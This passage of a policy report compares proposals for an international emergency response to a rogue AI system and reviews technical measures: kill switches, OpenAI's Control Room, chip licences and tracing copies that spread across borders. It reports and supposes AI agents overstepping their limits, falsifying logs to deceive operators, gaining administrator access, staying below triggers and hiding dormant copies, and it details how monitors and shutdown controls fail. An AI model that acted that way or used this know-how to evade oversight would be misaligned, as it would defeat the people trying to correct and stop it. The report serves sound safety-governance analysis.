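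Miotti's treaty doesn't specify who activates an emergency plan, or whether one state can require another to activate one. States would report suspected dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, and their leaders would have a hotline. The treaty commits states only to negotiate about an international agency, whose listed tasks are verification, research and adjusting the training limits. States would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, with no deadline.

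*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give the central role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a threshold for regulation and periodically examine models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, participating states would have to make sure that development paused. To be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China.

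The recommendations contain no emergency procedure and no rule for disagreement between institutes. If the British institute considers an American model too dangerous and the American institute clears it, it is unclear whose finding counts. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would need to recognise each other's results. In practice, the decision might therefore often fall to the developer's home government, which may well have the most to lose from stopping the model.

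Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree to binding rules before a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, their report for the British policy institute Chatham House, calls for officials to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. Their precedent is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft of the amendment, which phases down certain refrigerant gases, was ready years before states had the political will to adopt it.

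States would have to settle an agreement's scope and main obligations when drafting it, but keep other parts modular so that they could adapt them to the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines" that would activate a protocol if crossed. Existing international organisations could hold some of these protocols and use them within their own mandates, without waiting for a new treaty.

Each government would prepare domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and contact their foreign counterparts, subject to limits set by the courts. Safety institutes would get a formal, funded role in crises. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the institutes' international network could also host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence.

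Much of this plan concerns the rules governments would adopt after a crisis. In the first hours, it relies on national powers and on kill switches that companies have built into their own systems. There is no international vote. If country A's conditions are met, its powers take effect, but country B's take effect only if B has adopted similar conditions. An agreement prepared in advance could settle those conditions.

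| | MIRI's draft | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, and technical staff | Each state | National safety institutes | Each government, with advice from institutes |
| Trigger | Worrying behaviour in a training run, or a security risk from waiting | No common trigger | A finding of unacceptable risk | Red lines and conditions fixed beforehand |
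| Vote | Both members must agree; either can veto staff decisions | None | No rule given | None between states |
| Speed | Immediate for staff orders; five days to answer a complaint | "Swiftly", with no deadline | No deadline | Automatic within each state |
| Powers | Pause training; change limits for 30 days | Stop training; withdraw a model | Pause development | Demand data; restrict a system temporarily |
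| Appeal | To the same council | Negotiation | None given | National courts |

### A vote, a delegation or an automatic measure

If states vote during the emergency, each can examine the evidence and consent to the particular measure. But officials have to find and brief ministers in several time zones while the system is still running, and a minister who is unsure can delay the vote by asking for more information.

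*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put a time limit on this stage. Its 15-member council consisted of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. They had 24 hours to look for consensus and then decided by majority. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The vote only settled whether to keep an emergency change that the Director-General had already made, so the first response did not have to wait for it.

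They chose to delegate instead. States agree in advance on what technical staff may order, and the staff can then act within minutes. For containment, a treaty might, for example, allow a duty team to disconnect a listed data centre from outside networks for up to 48 hours, but not to cut its power or delete anything. None of the four proposals contains such a clause. Because governments would be consenting to a type of measure before knowing when or against whom the staff would use it, they would probably insist on a short list of permitted orders and a way to remove the person in charge. Under MIRI's draft, the Council can recall the Director-General.

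An automatic measure takes effect without anyone having to make a decision during the emergency. The domestic powers Wilkinson and colleagues describe partly work this way, although an official still has to choose how to use them once they are in force. Automatic measures are the fastest option, but they need a trigger that someone can observe reliably. "The operator's stop command has failed twice" could work, but "the system is out of control" is too vague. If the trigger is published, a capable system might learn to stay just below it, and a hostile state might set it off on purpose to shut down a competitor.

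An expiry date makes both delegation and automatic measures easier to accept. A state that fears a permanent shutdown may tolerate one that ends on a known date unless states renew it. The difficulty is deciding who can renew it. Under MIRI's draft, an emergency change needs the approval of both the United States and China to last beyond day 30, so either can end it then by withholding approval, or earlier by veto. Ending a limit on training this way may do little harm, since a training run takes time, but ending the containment of a system is much more dangerous because surviving copies could restart.

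One way around this would be to make the end of a measure depend on evidence. Staff could isolate a data centre for two days on their own authority, and a majority of states could extend the isolation for a month. After that, it would continue only if a technical panel reported that copies were still active. None of the four proposals is this detailed, and governments might reject the last step because it takes the final decision away from them.

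### How many votes should it take?

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how different voting rules trade off missed emergencies against false alarms. Suppose a council has five members who judge each alarm independently. Each member recognises a real emergency 80% of the time and mistakes a harmless event for one 10% of the time.

If one vote is enough to start containment, the council misses a real emergency only when all five members miss it, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.03%. But it responds wrongly to a harmless event if even one member misjudges it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Under unanimity, all five must recognise a real emergency, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%. For thresholds of two to four votes, the probability of activation is the sum of the probabilities of each number of votes that meets the threshold.

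| Votes needed | Acts on a harmless event | Acts on a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

A three-of-five rule looks like the best compromise, since it avoids nearly all mistaken shutdowns and still catches most real emergencies. Requiring unanimity would prevent almost every mistaken shutdown, but it would let two out of three real emergencies continue.

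When real emergencies are rare, a larger share of the council's activations will be mistakes. Suppose 100 alarms reach the council and only one is real. If three votes are needed, the council would on average act on 0.94 real emergencies and 0.85 harmless events, so almost half of its activations would be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed emergency is compared with a needless activation. On these figures, requiring three votes instead of five is worthwhile if missing an emergency is at least 1.4 times as bad as activating needlessly, while lowering the requirement from three votes to one is worthwhile only if it is about 700 times as bad.

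The voting rule should therefore depend on the measure, since a single rule for every measure would be too cautious about the mild ones or too permissive about the severe ones. Disconnecting one data centre for a day does fairly little harm, and a missed catastrophe could easily be 700 times worse, so there is a good case for letting any one member order the disconnection. Cutting power to whole regions could itself kill people, so a council should need at least three votes for that, and probably more.

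MIRI's council has two members, and both must agree. With the same error rates, it would approve action in 64% of real emergencies and 1% of harmless events. Letting the Director-General act first puts the order in force while the members decide, but it does not raise the 64%, because either member can still veto the order.

The MIRI team also mentions a measure that would work the opposite way. To discourage either country from leaving the agreement, the United States and China could build kill switches into large chip clusters that let each permanently shut off the other's. If either country could use its switch whenever it believed there was an emergency, they would respond to 96% of real emergencies but also to 19% of harmless events. Because the shutdown would be permanent, a 19% false alarm rate would be intolerable.

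The calculation leaves out at least two things. First, members would rarely judge independently, because most would rely on the same logs and the same few laboratories. In the extreme case, where all five believe one report, every voting rule gives 80% detection and 10% false activation, so a majority vote offers no protection against a bad report. Second, a system that falsified its logs, as the agents did in the Hugging Face attack, could mislead the whole council at once. Giving members separate sources of evidence may matter as much as the number of votes.

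States also vote according to their interests. Suppose one of the five members is the developer's home country and always votes no. The council can then never act if it requires unanimity, but if it requires three votes, it still acts in 82% of real emergencies. If one member is instead a commercial rival that always votes yes, false activations under the three-vote rule rise from 0.9% to about 5%. Majority rule therefore works fairly well with one biased member, but two members who trade votes would be a bigger problem.

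### Objections and replies

A council of two looks like rule by the great powers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in a conference version of MIRI's draft, reply that the United States and China are essential to any such agreement, and that it can respond and adapt best when few parties have to approve changes. They expect that other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI may join the Council later. This is a reasonable case for giving both countries a say over limits on their own industries, but a much weaker one for letting them judge their own conduct. If the United States attacked a foreign data centre under the agreement, the Council would review the attack. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States could apparently block a finding against itself.

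The MIRI team also accepts that a government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. It argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control. That comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon.

A state might also invoke an emergency to hurt a competitor. Under MIRI's draft, any supervised training run in a member country needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The developer must disclose its code and data, and the Technical Body shares information about the run with both governments. Under the earlier version, the agency would have kept that information to itself unless it found a violation. The newer draft has some safeguards, such as a log of who sees the data and a ban on inspectors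 taking any away. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

Containment would need further protection against commercial misuse, because even a two-day disconnection could send an operator's customers to a rival. Governments could exclude a state from voting if its companies stood to gain directly, although that might exclude both the United States and China from most decisions. It might be more practical to require written reasons for every order and to compensate the operator after a false alarm. Compensation would also make engineers less afraid to report a problem early.

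Others object that any international procedure will be too slow. Wilkinson and colleagues largely agree about bodies that work by consensus, but they think long multilateral talks can still produce the common language and red lines that officials rely on in private conversations during a crisis. To avoid delay, they propose negotiating beforehand, while MIRI proposes letting technical staff act first. Both approaches should work for measures that states have accepted in advance. For anything unforeseen, governments would still have to negotiate during the emergency.

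Most countries would have no vote under MIRI's draft, even on measures affecting data centres on their own soil. MIRI argues that an agreement can be effective without worldwide membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But a state that joined mainly to keep its supply of chips might be reluctant to disconnect a hospital's computer system when asked.

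Wilkinson and colleagues pay more attention to such states. They warn that poorer countries could be shut out of decisions in a crisis, and propose regional crisis centres and shared facilities for investigating incidents. They add that middle powers such as Singapore, Switzerland and the Netherlands have some influence because they can host talks, cast deciding votes and control parts of the supply chain. A modest addition to MIRI's draft would give any state where a measure takes effect a temporary vote on that measure. This would slow decisions when a system was running in 30 countries, but in the example it would add only B and C to the vote.

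### Washington and Beijing in November 2026

No government has adopted any of these proposals. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the United States had no incentive to restrict its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate the industry at home. They thought China could not accept verification that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

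On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. The same day, Xi called for closer coordination on safety. This is more encouraging for supporters of an international body, but coordination between governments is a much smaller commitment than letting such a body give orders to Chinese data centres.

Trump seems to object to global institutions, but may not object to every arrangement with China, since he announced "joint guardrails" with Beijing a day after objecting. If so, he would find a council with two members easier to accept than one with 15. He would probably still object to a Technical Body that could pause an American company's training run on its own authority. Both governments would give up less under national emergency plans with matching triggers, along the lines of Miotti's treaty or the Chatham House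 report, because each would keep control over its own territory.

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, from May 2026, describes a gradual path to adoption. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September would belong to the second stage.

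MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat as a reason for some hope. Such alliances depend on both sides believing in the threat, and the United States and China have not yet publicly agreed on what would count as an AI emergency.

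## Technical measures inside known data centres

Suppose governments A, B and C agree that the system is out of control and know every data centre where it runs. Engineers at those sites can take steps ranging from revoking a password to cutting the power. The milder steps may fail, while the harsher ones interrupt unrelated services.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that officials ask four questions. Where is the incident coming from? What is the least disruptive measure that would stop it? Who controls that measure, and how can officials reach them? How will anyone confirm that it worked? The third is easy to overlook. In the example, the company can revoke a password from its headquarters in A, but if it rents machines in B, only the data centre's operator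 there can switch off the power.

### Six measures

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an operator that cooperates and has practised.

| Measure | What it stops | Who acts | Speed | What it breaks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools and credentials | Actions through those tools and accounts | The developer, or the customer running the agent | Minutes | The agent's own tasks | Issue new credentials |
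| Cut outside connections | Contact with machines elsewhere | Data centre operator or cloud provider | Minutes | Other services on the same connection | Reconnect, a few addresses at a time |
| Stop copying of weights | New copies | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Adding servers | Restore access to the file |
| Limit or stop use | The model's output | Whoever serves the model to users | Seconds to minutes | Every service that relies on the model | Readmit users in stages |
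| Pause training | Further changes to the model | Developer | Minutes | Research schedules | Resume from the last saved version |
| Power down the chips | All computing on them | Data centre operator | Minutes | Everything else on those machines | Restart the machines, then each service |

The order is approximate, because engineers can apply most of these measures narrowly or broadly. Disconnecting a single chip, for example, affects far fewer people than blocking thousands of network addresses.

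An AI agent acts through tools, such as an email program, and credentials, which are passwords or equivalent digital tokens. Withdrawing these is the most precise measure because engineers can single out one agent. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product for this called "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

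Engineers can only revoke credentials they know about, however. In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials and rebuilt an internal service the agents had misused. Agents regained internet access on July 8, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Withdrawing access also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction sent to another system, which may not be cancelled when the agent is stopped. Somebody therefore has to check each system the agent contacted.

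Cutting a system's outside connections helps with credentials nobody knows about, because the system can no longer reach the accounts they open. Gulf News reports that August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised that emergency controls may need to break the links between agents and the machines running their models. The program that carries out an agent's actions often runs on a different computer from the model, perhaps in another country. Once engineers break the link, that program receives no further instructions.

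If the data centre's operator refuses to help, officials have to go to the telecommunications companies that connect the building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), warns that officials would have to reach many private companies, and that missing a single route is a problem.

If no copy of the weights has left the building, preventing one from leaving is probably the most urgent job. Engineers can withdraw permission to read the weight file or isolate the disks that hold it. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Engineers can also cap outgoing traffic. The one-terabyte file that takes 13 minutes to send over a fast connection would take more than nine days at ten megabits per second. That is still enough for several hundred pages of text a second, so the cap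 would hardly affect a site that serves text to a few hundred people. But the commands used in a cyberattack are also short, so the cap would do little to stop one.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Stopping inference halts the model on every server where the order takes effect. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, lists less drastic measures, including slowing the model down, restricting its users, reducing its share of the chips and disabling a particular ability. It also lists moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which could matter more to a hospital than the other measures.

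Pausing training affects few outsiders, since hardly any of them use an unfinished model. It ranks high on the list because it can delay a whole research programme. It doesn't stop finished copies running in B and C, but a model can also cause trouble during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and is rewarded when it succeeds. It has to produce output to attempt them, so stopping inference also stalls this training.

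Powering down the chips is technically simple if the operator cooperates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while a system remains in data centres. Cutting off the electricity from outside is much less reliable. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A government that ordered the electricity company to cut the supply might therefore cause a blackout in the surrounding area without stopping the system.

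### When to leave the power on

Much of the evidence investigators need is in a server's working memory, which empties when the power goes off. This memory can show which programs were running and what the system was doing. Isolating the server while leaving it on preserves this evidence, but a system that is still running could tamper with it, so engineers should copy the logs elsewhere first. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation).

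The second reason is that other users may rely on the model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. Suppose a hospital in B uses the model to check prescriptions. Engineers could cut every outside connection except the hospital's, move the hospital to an earlier version running elsewhere, and then stop the newer one. Until they finish, the hospital's connection remains a possible way for the system to get out of the data centre. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the move takes, so the hospital should have a backup ready and have practised switching to it.

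B is also more likely to agree to a measure it can easily undo, such as two days of isolation. Engineers can start the isolation while officials argue about any further measures.

These are good reasons to begin with milder measures, but those measures would fail in some cases. Colgan and colleagues describe one in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates extra credentials in the firm's name and feeds the firm falsified logs. Nobody has a complete list of its accounts, so revoking them fails. The model's developer can't stop it either, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

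The data centre's operator could still disconnect the machines or switch them off. With hospitals already under attack, the operator should probably disconnect the agent immediately rather than try the milder measures one at a time.

Containment also fails if the system can alter the controls that enforce it. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters on July 19. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. If engineers no longer trust their control software, pulling out the network cables by hand is a useful compromise, because software cannot plug them back in and the contents of memory survive. If engineers can't find all the cables quickly, they should cut the power, including the backup supply.

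### How OpenAI stops a research job

OpenAI has published more than most companies about its emergency controls. Under a rule it set in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts from the systems that monitor its models must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which seems right for research, where a needless pause does limited harm. OpenAI said it eventually aimed to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

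On November 9, it announced a system that goes part of the way. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A researcher starts a job, which registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. The job must have an approved safety case, meaning a written argument that it is safe to run.
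2. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for that job.

The researcher's own program may keep running, but it gets nothing further from the model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the control in the engine because research programs vary widely and change often, whereas the engines share a small amount of common code. The 35-second delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

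That would save little time compared with detection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in August the company was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If staff then used their full 30 minutes, the stop order would come after an hour, by which time a system could have sent out four copies of a one-terabyte file over a fast connection. Letting the monitor order the stop itself would save far more time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor, an AI model, can now do so during the training of OpenAI's most advanced models.

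An automatic stop depends on a monitor detecting the problem. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved them using what it learned from that incident, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle a different one. Axios reports that monitors at Anthropic, another leading developer, made ten attempts at detecting each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

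CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says the systems that serve its customers are more centralised and already have a way to take a model down.

If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This is a sensible default for research, but in a commercial service it would cause outages for customers. OpenAI has described a case in which a protective mechanism paused part of the system that allocates chips to its models. The pause contributed to about 30 minutes of errors and delays for customers, although no model had misbehaved.

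### Starting again

Restarting takes longer than stopping, because engineers need to find out what went wrong and fix it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job separately. It gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. Many jobs were still on hold in mid-August.

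OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28, when, it says, the run met new safety and security requirements. After another incident in September, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. The Insider reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

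OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar restart. After a model failed in new ways during internal use, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group.

Even a restart without a safety investigation can take hours. In December 2024, a faulty internal change disrupted all of OpenAI's services. According to OpenAI, its API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, took 2 hours and 20 minutes to recover substantially and 4 hours and 22 minutes to recover fully. A hospital that depends on a model should plan for at least that long without it.

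In an international emergency, governments would also have to agree on who can approve a restart. OpenAI says it has written clearer rules on this for its own runs. Countries A, B and C could restart a single isolated site first and let engineers from all three countries watch it before restarting the others. This would slow recovery, but a hidden fault would affect one site instead of several.

### Chips that need a licence

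All the measures so far rely on the developer, the data centre's operator or another company to carry out an order. A hardware-enabled mechanism would build part of the control into the chip. In the simplest version, the chip works only while it has a current licence from an outside authority. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews several designs. One by a researcher named Petrie would work roughly like this:

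1. The manufacturer writes the authority's public key permanently into the chip. A public key is a number that can check a digital signature but can't produce one. The authority keeps secret the matching private key, which produces signatures.
2. When the chip needs a new licence, it generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature as a licence.
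4. The chip checks the signature and restores its usage allowance. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence.
5. The chip counts down its allowance as it works. At zero, it stops working properly.

Petrie would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. The circuits would take up little space. Each uses up to about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use up to about 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

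An allowance can be an amount of computing or a period of time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an amount of computing, so that large training runs would need repeated approval. A time limit is better for emergencies, because a chip that had been idle for a month could still have its full computing allowance, whereas a one-day licence would have expired.

The designers also have to decide what happens when a licence expires. Under a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would have the computing power of 100 at full speed. That would practically end a large training run, but it might be enough to run a few slow copies of a dangerous system. An emergency licence should therefore probably stop the chip completely.

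Another drawback of a basic licence is that it stops everything on the chip, whoever is using it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more selective version in which an outside party approves individual jobs. The authority could then refuse permission for the rogue system's job while the hospital's job continued on the same chips. But the outside party might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms to judge what it was approving, and companies would resist that.

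### Two keys out of three

Whoever controls the licences can switch off other countries' chips, and Ansari expects many states to find this concentration of power unacceptable. One answer is to divide the power among three parties, A, B and C. Each could hold a private key, and the chips would accept only instructions signed by at least two of them. There are two ways to set this up.

Under the stop rule, the chips run until two states sign an order to stop them. Under the run rule, they stop unless two states sign a new licence, for example every 24 hours. If there are three states and all of them can be reached, both rules produce the same outcome, because whichever side has two votes wins. If too few states respond to give either side two votes, the chips keep running under the stop rule but stop under the run rule when the current licence expires.

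| Situation | Stop rule | Run rule |
|---|---|---|
| A wants to stop; B and C want to continue | Chips run | Chips run |
| A and B want to stop; C wants to continue | Chips stop when the order arrives | Chips stop when the licence expires |
| A wants to stop; B wants to continue; C is unreachable | Chips run | Chips stop at expiry |
| No message reaches the data centre | Chips run | Chips stop at expiry |

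The last row shows the main weakness of each rule. Under the stop rule, a broken connection does no harm on an ordinary day but would leave the system running in an emergency. Under the run rule, the system eventually stops even if nobody can reach the site, but a long network failure would also stop every hospital service there.

Requiring signatures from two of the three governments under the run rule is far more practical than requiring all three. As a rough estimate, suppose each government misses one daily renewal in 100, and the misses are unrelated. The probability that at least two miss the same day is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so the chips would stop needlessly about once every nine years. If all three had to sign, the probability of a stoppage on any given day would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the chips would stop needlessly about 11 times a year. A single network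 fault could block several governments' renewals at once, so the true probability for two signatures would be higher.

Shorter licences stop a dangerous system sooner. With a 24-hour licence, A and B might have to wait almost a day for the chips to stop, which is far too long. Hourly licences would cut the wait but, at the same rate of missed renewals, would cause two or three needless stoppages a year.

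Combining the rules would work better. Two signatures could stop the chips immediately, and if the order didn't get through, the chips would stop when their 24-hour licence expired. Governments could renew the licence every 12 hours so that one missed renewal would not stop the chips. They would also need a separate, protected line for stop orders, because engineers who cut a data centre's outside connections could otherwise block the order.

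The default could differ between sites. A research cluster can fail closed, as OpenAI's does. For a site that serves hospitals, the stop rule alone may be safer until the hospitals have tested backups.

Under either rule, A and C could stop chips in B over B's objection, which is consistent with coordinated containment only if B accepted the arrangement beforehand. The choice of the third state also matters greatly, because if the United States and China held two of the keys, the holder of the third would decide whenever they disagreed.

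Most published proposals concern approval to run chips or start training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, describes multiparty control as sharing the power to begin a large training run. Ansari classes this as speculative and found no prototype. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to manage them or what to do when a signatory doesn't respond. Replacing a stolen key would be especially difficult if manufacturers had permanently written the matching public key into millions of chips. Ansari found only concepts, without detailed designs, for a shared power to disable chips.

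### How ready the technology is

Barnett and colleagues at MIRI rated the technical readiness of many such measures in July 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means real use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototypes exist.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or restricting use at the data centre, including kill switches for chips | High |
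| Protecting model weights | Medium |
| Monitoring or restricting use through mechanisms in the chip | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through software | Low |

A high rating doesn't mean anyone has installed the equipment or agreed on who may use it. The ratings cover planned restrictions on AI, while Barnett and colleagues discuss emergency shutdown separately and give no ratings for it.

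The low rating for software may still hold even though OpenAI now has Control Room, because OpenAI controls its own engines and wants the system to work. Barnett and colleagues were considering governments that need to restrict other people's computers, and they warned that software may be easier to subvert than other methods. In an emergency, if the company is as alarmed as the governments are, its own software may be the fastest tool available. If it is hiding something, the governments will need controls it can't change and evidence of compliance that doesn't come from the company.

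Chip-based controls have advanced less. Nvidia launched Sentry on September 28, 2026. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor and quarantine agents that exceed their limits. Sentry could help an operator contain a system, but it is not a licence controlled by several states. Some of the technology for such a licence exists. The H100 can check that its firmware carries a valid signature and report this to another computer, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Ansari nevertheless concluded in April 2026 that off-switches built into chips still needed research and development.

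*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a slightly more hopeful estimate, that approval of individual jobs could be feasible in two to five years. But it warns that such a limit could be very hard to make robust on existing hardware. It also describes the option of updating the chips' built-in software so that they perform only approved functions.

Governments could speed up the development of these mechanisms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a US defence contract with Nvidia to design them. Export controls may provide an earlier use for them, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), because buyers abroad could use the chips to show that they were complying with their licences. But China would be reluctant to accept a mechanism designed to enforce American export rules,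 and would want to examine the design to make sure that it contained no extra key.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest and possibly not until the end of 2034.

Governments could adopt a simpler version of the two-of-three rule much sooner, using the data centre controls that Barnett and colleagues rate as ready. Each government would give a signing key to a duty officer, and the operators of listed data centres would agree to disconnect or power down named machines when they received two valid signatures. Ordinary software can check the signatures. The weak point is that an operator could ignore the order, so each site might also need an inspector with access to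 the switches.

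## Containing a system that has spread across borders

An order to disconnect a machine works only if officials know which machine to disconnect. Suppose the company in country A discovers copies of its system on computers it didn't know about. Somebody rented a few under false names, and the rest belong to people who don't know the system is there. The governments of countries A, B and C still agree on what to do, but they now have to search for the system while it may be spreading.

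### The response in order

Investigators start by finding the physical machines. In the emergency appendix to their July 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. An address at a cloud company leads fairly quickly to a customer's account, but one at a home internet provider may lead only to a household, whose computer may be relaying traffic for another machine. Watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output, might also help identify the system. If copies are running on personal computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), tracing them could be "effectively impossible".

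The search is easier if only the programs that carry out an agent's actions have spread. These programs still have to contact a model, so whoever runs the model can see their requests and stop answering them. If the model's weights have spread too, a copy can work without contacting anyone.

Officials then warn the machines' owners and hosting companies. An owner can unplug a computer at once and has the right to do so, which foreign police usually lack. The warning should go by telephone or another separate channel, because the system may be able to read the owner's email.

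The next step is to block accounts and payments, since a system needs more chips to run more copies of itself and has to rent or steal them. Barnett and colleagues propose strict identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, online financial services and websites for hiring freelancers. The freelancing websites are presumably included because a system could pay people to do what it can't do itself. The paper also suggests publicity campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with a rogue AI. Identity checks take a long time to introduce, so in an emergency companies without them could probably do little more than freeze suspicious accounts and stop accepting new customers.

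If the system keeps spreading, governments can isolate the affected networks and shut down cloud regions to deny it compute. Gruetzemacher classes these as Class 1 measures and thinks they could disrupt a system without a complete global internet shutdown, though copies would probably keep spreading in some places. This approach assumes that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, but a capable system might have moved to household devices. For accidents, he also wants states to negotiate in advance how they would cut links across borders. He does not work out how they would coordinate, and lists this among the most significant limitations of his framework.

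Removing a system's copies works best if all the governments involved act together, because any surviving copy can replicate. Suppose a system has 1,000 copies and can double their number every day. If three governments remove 99% of the copies, the remaining ten can grow back to 1,000 in about 6.6 days.

| Copies removed | Doublings needed to recover | If copies double daily | If copies double monthly |
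|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 3 days | 3 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 7 days | 7 months |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 days | 10 months |

Each time responders remove nine-tenths of the remaining copies, the system needs only 3.3 more doublings to recover, whereas slowing the doubling time from a day to a month makes every recovery about 30 times longer. These figures are invented and real growth would be less regular, but they suggest that slowing growth by restricting accounts and access to chips could achieve more than a long hunt for the last few copies.

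The last step is to watch for the system's return. The dormant clones that Gruetzemacher warns about could be weights stored in pieces on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments begin to lift their restrictions. He accepts that a system scattered this way might run extremely slowly. He recommends restarting machines in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal use. Replacing all the affected equipment would almost guarantee that the system could not return, but he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had been enormous.

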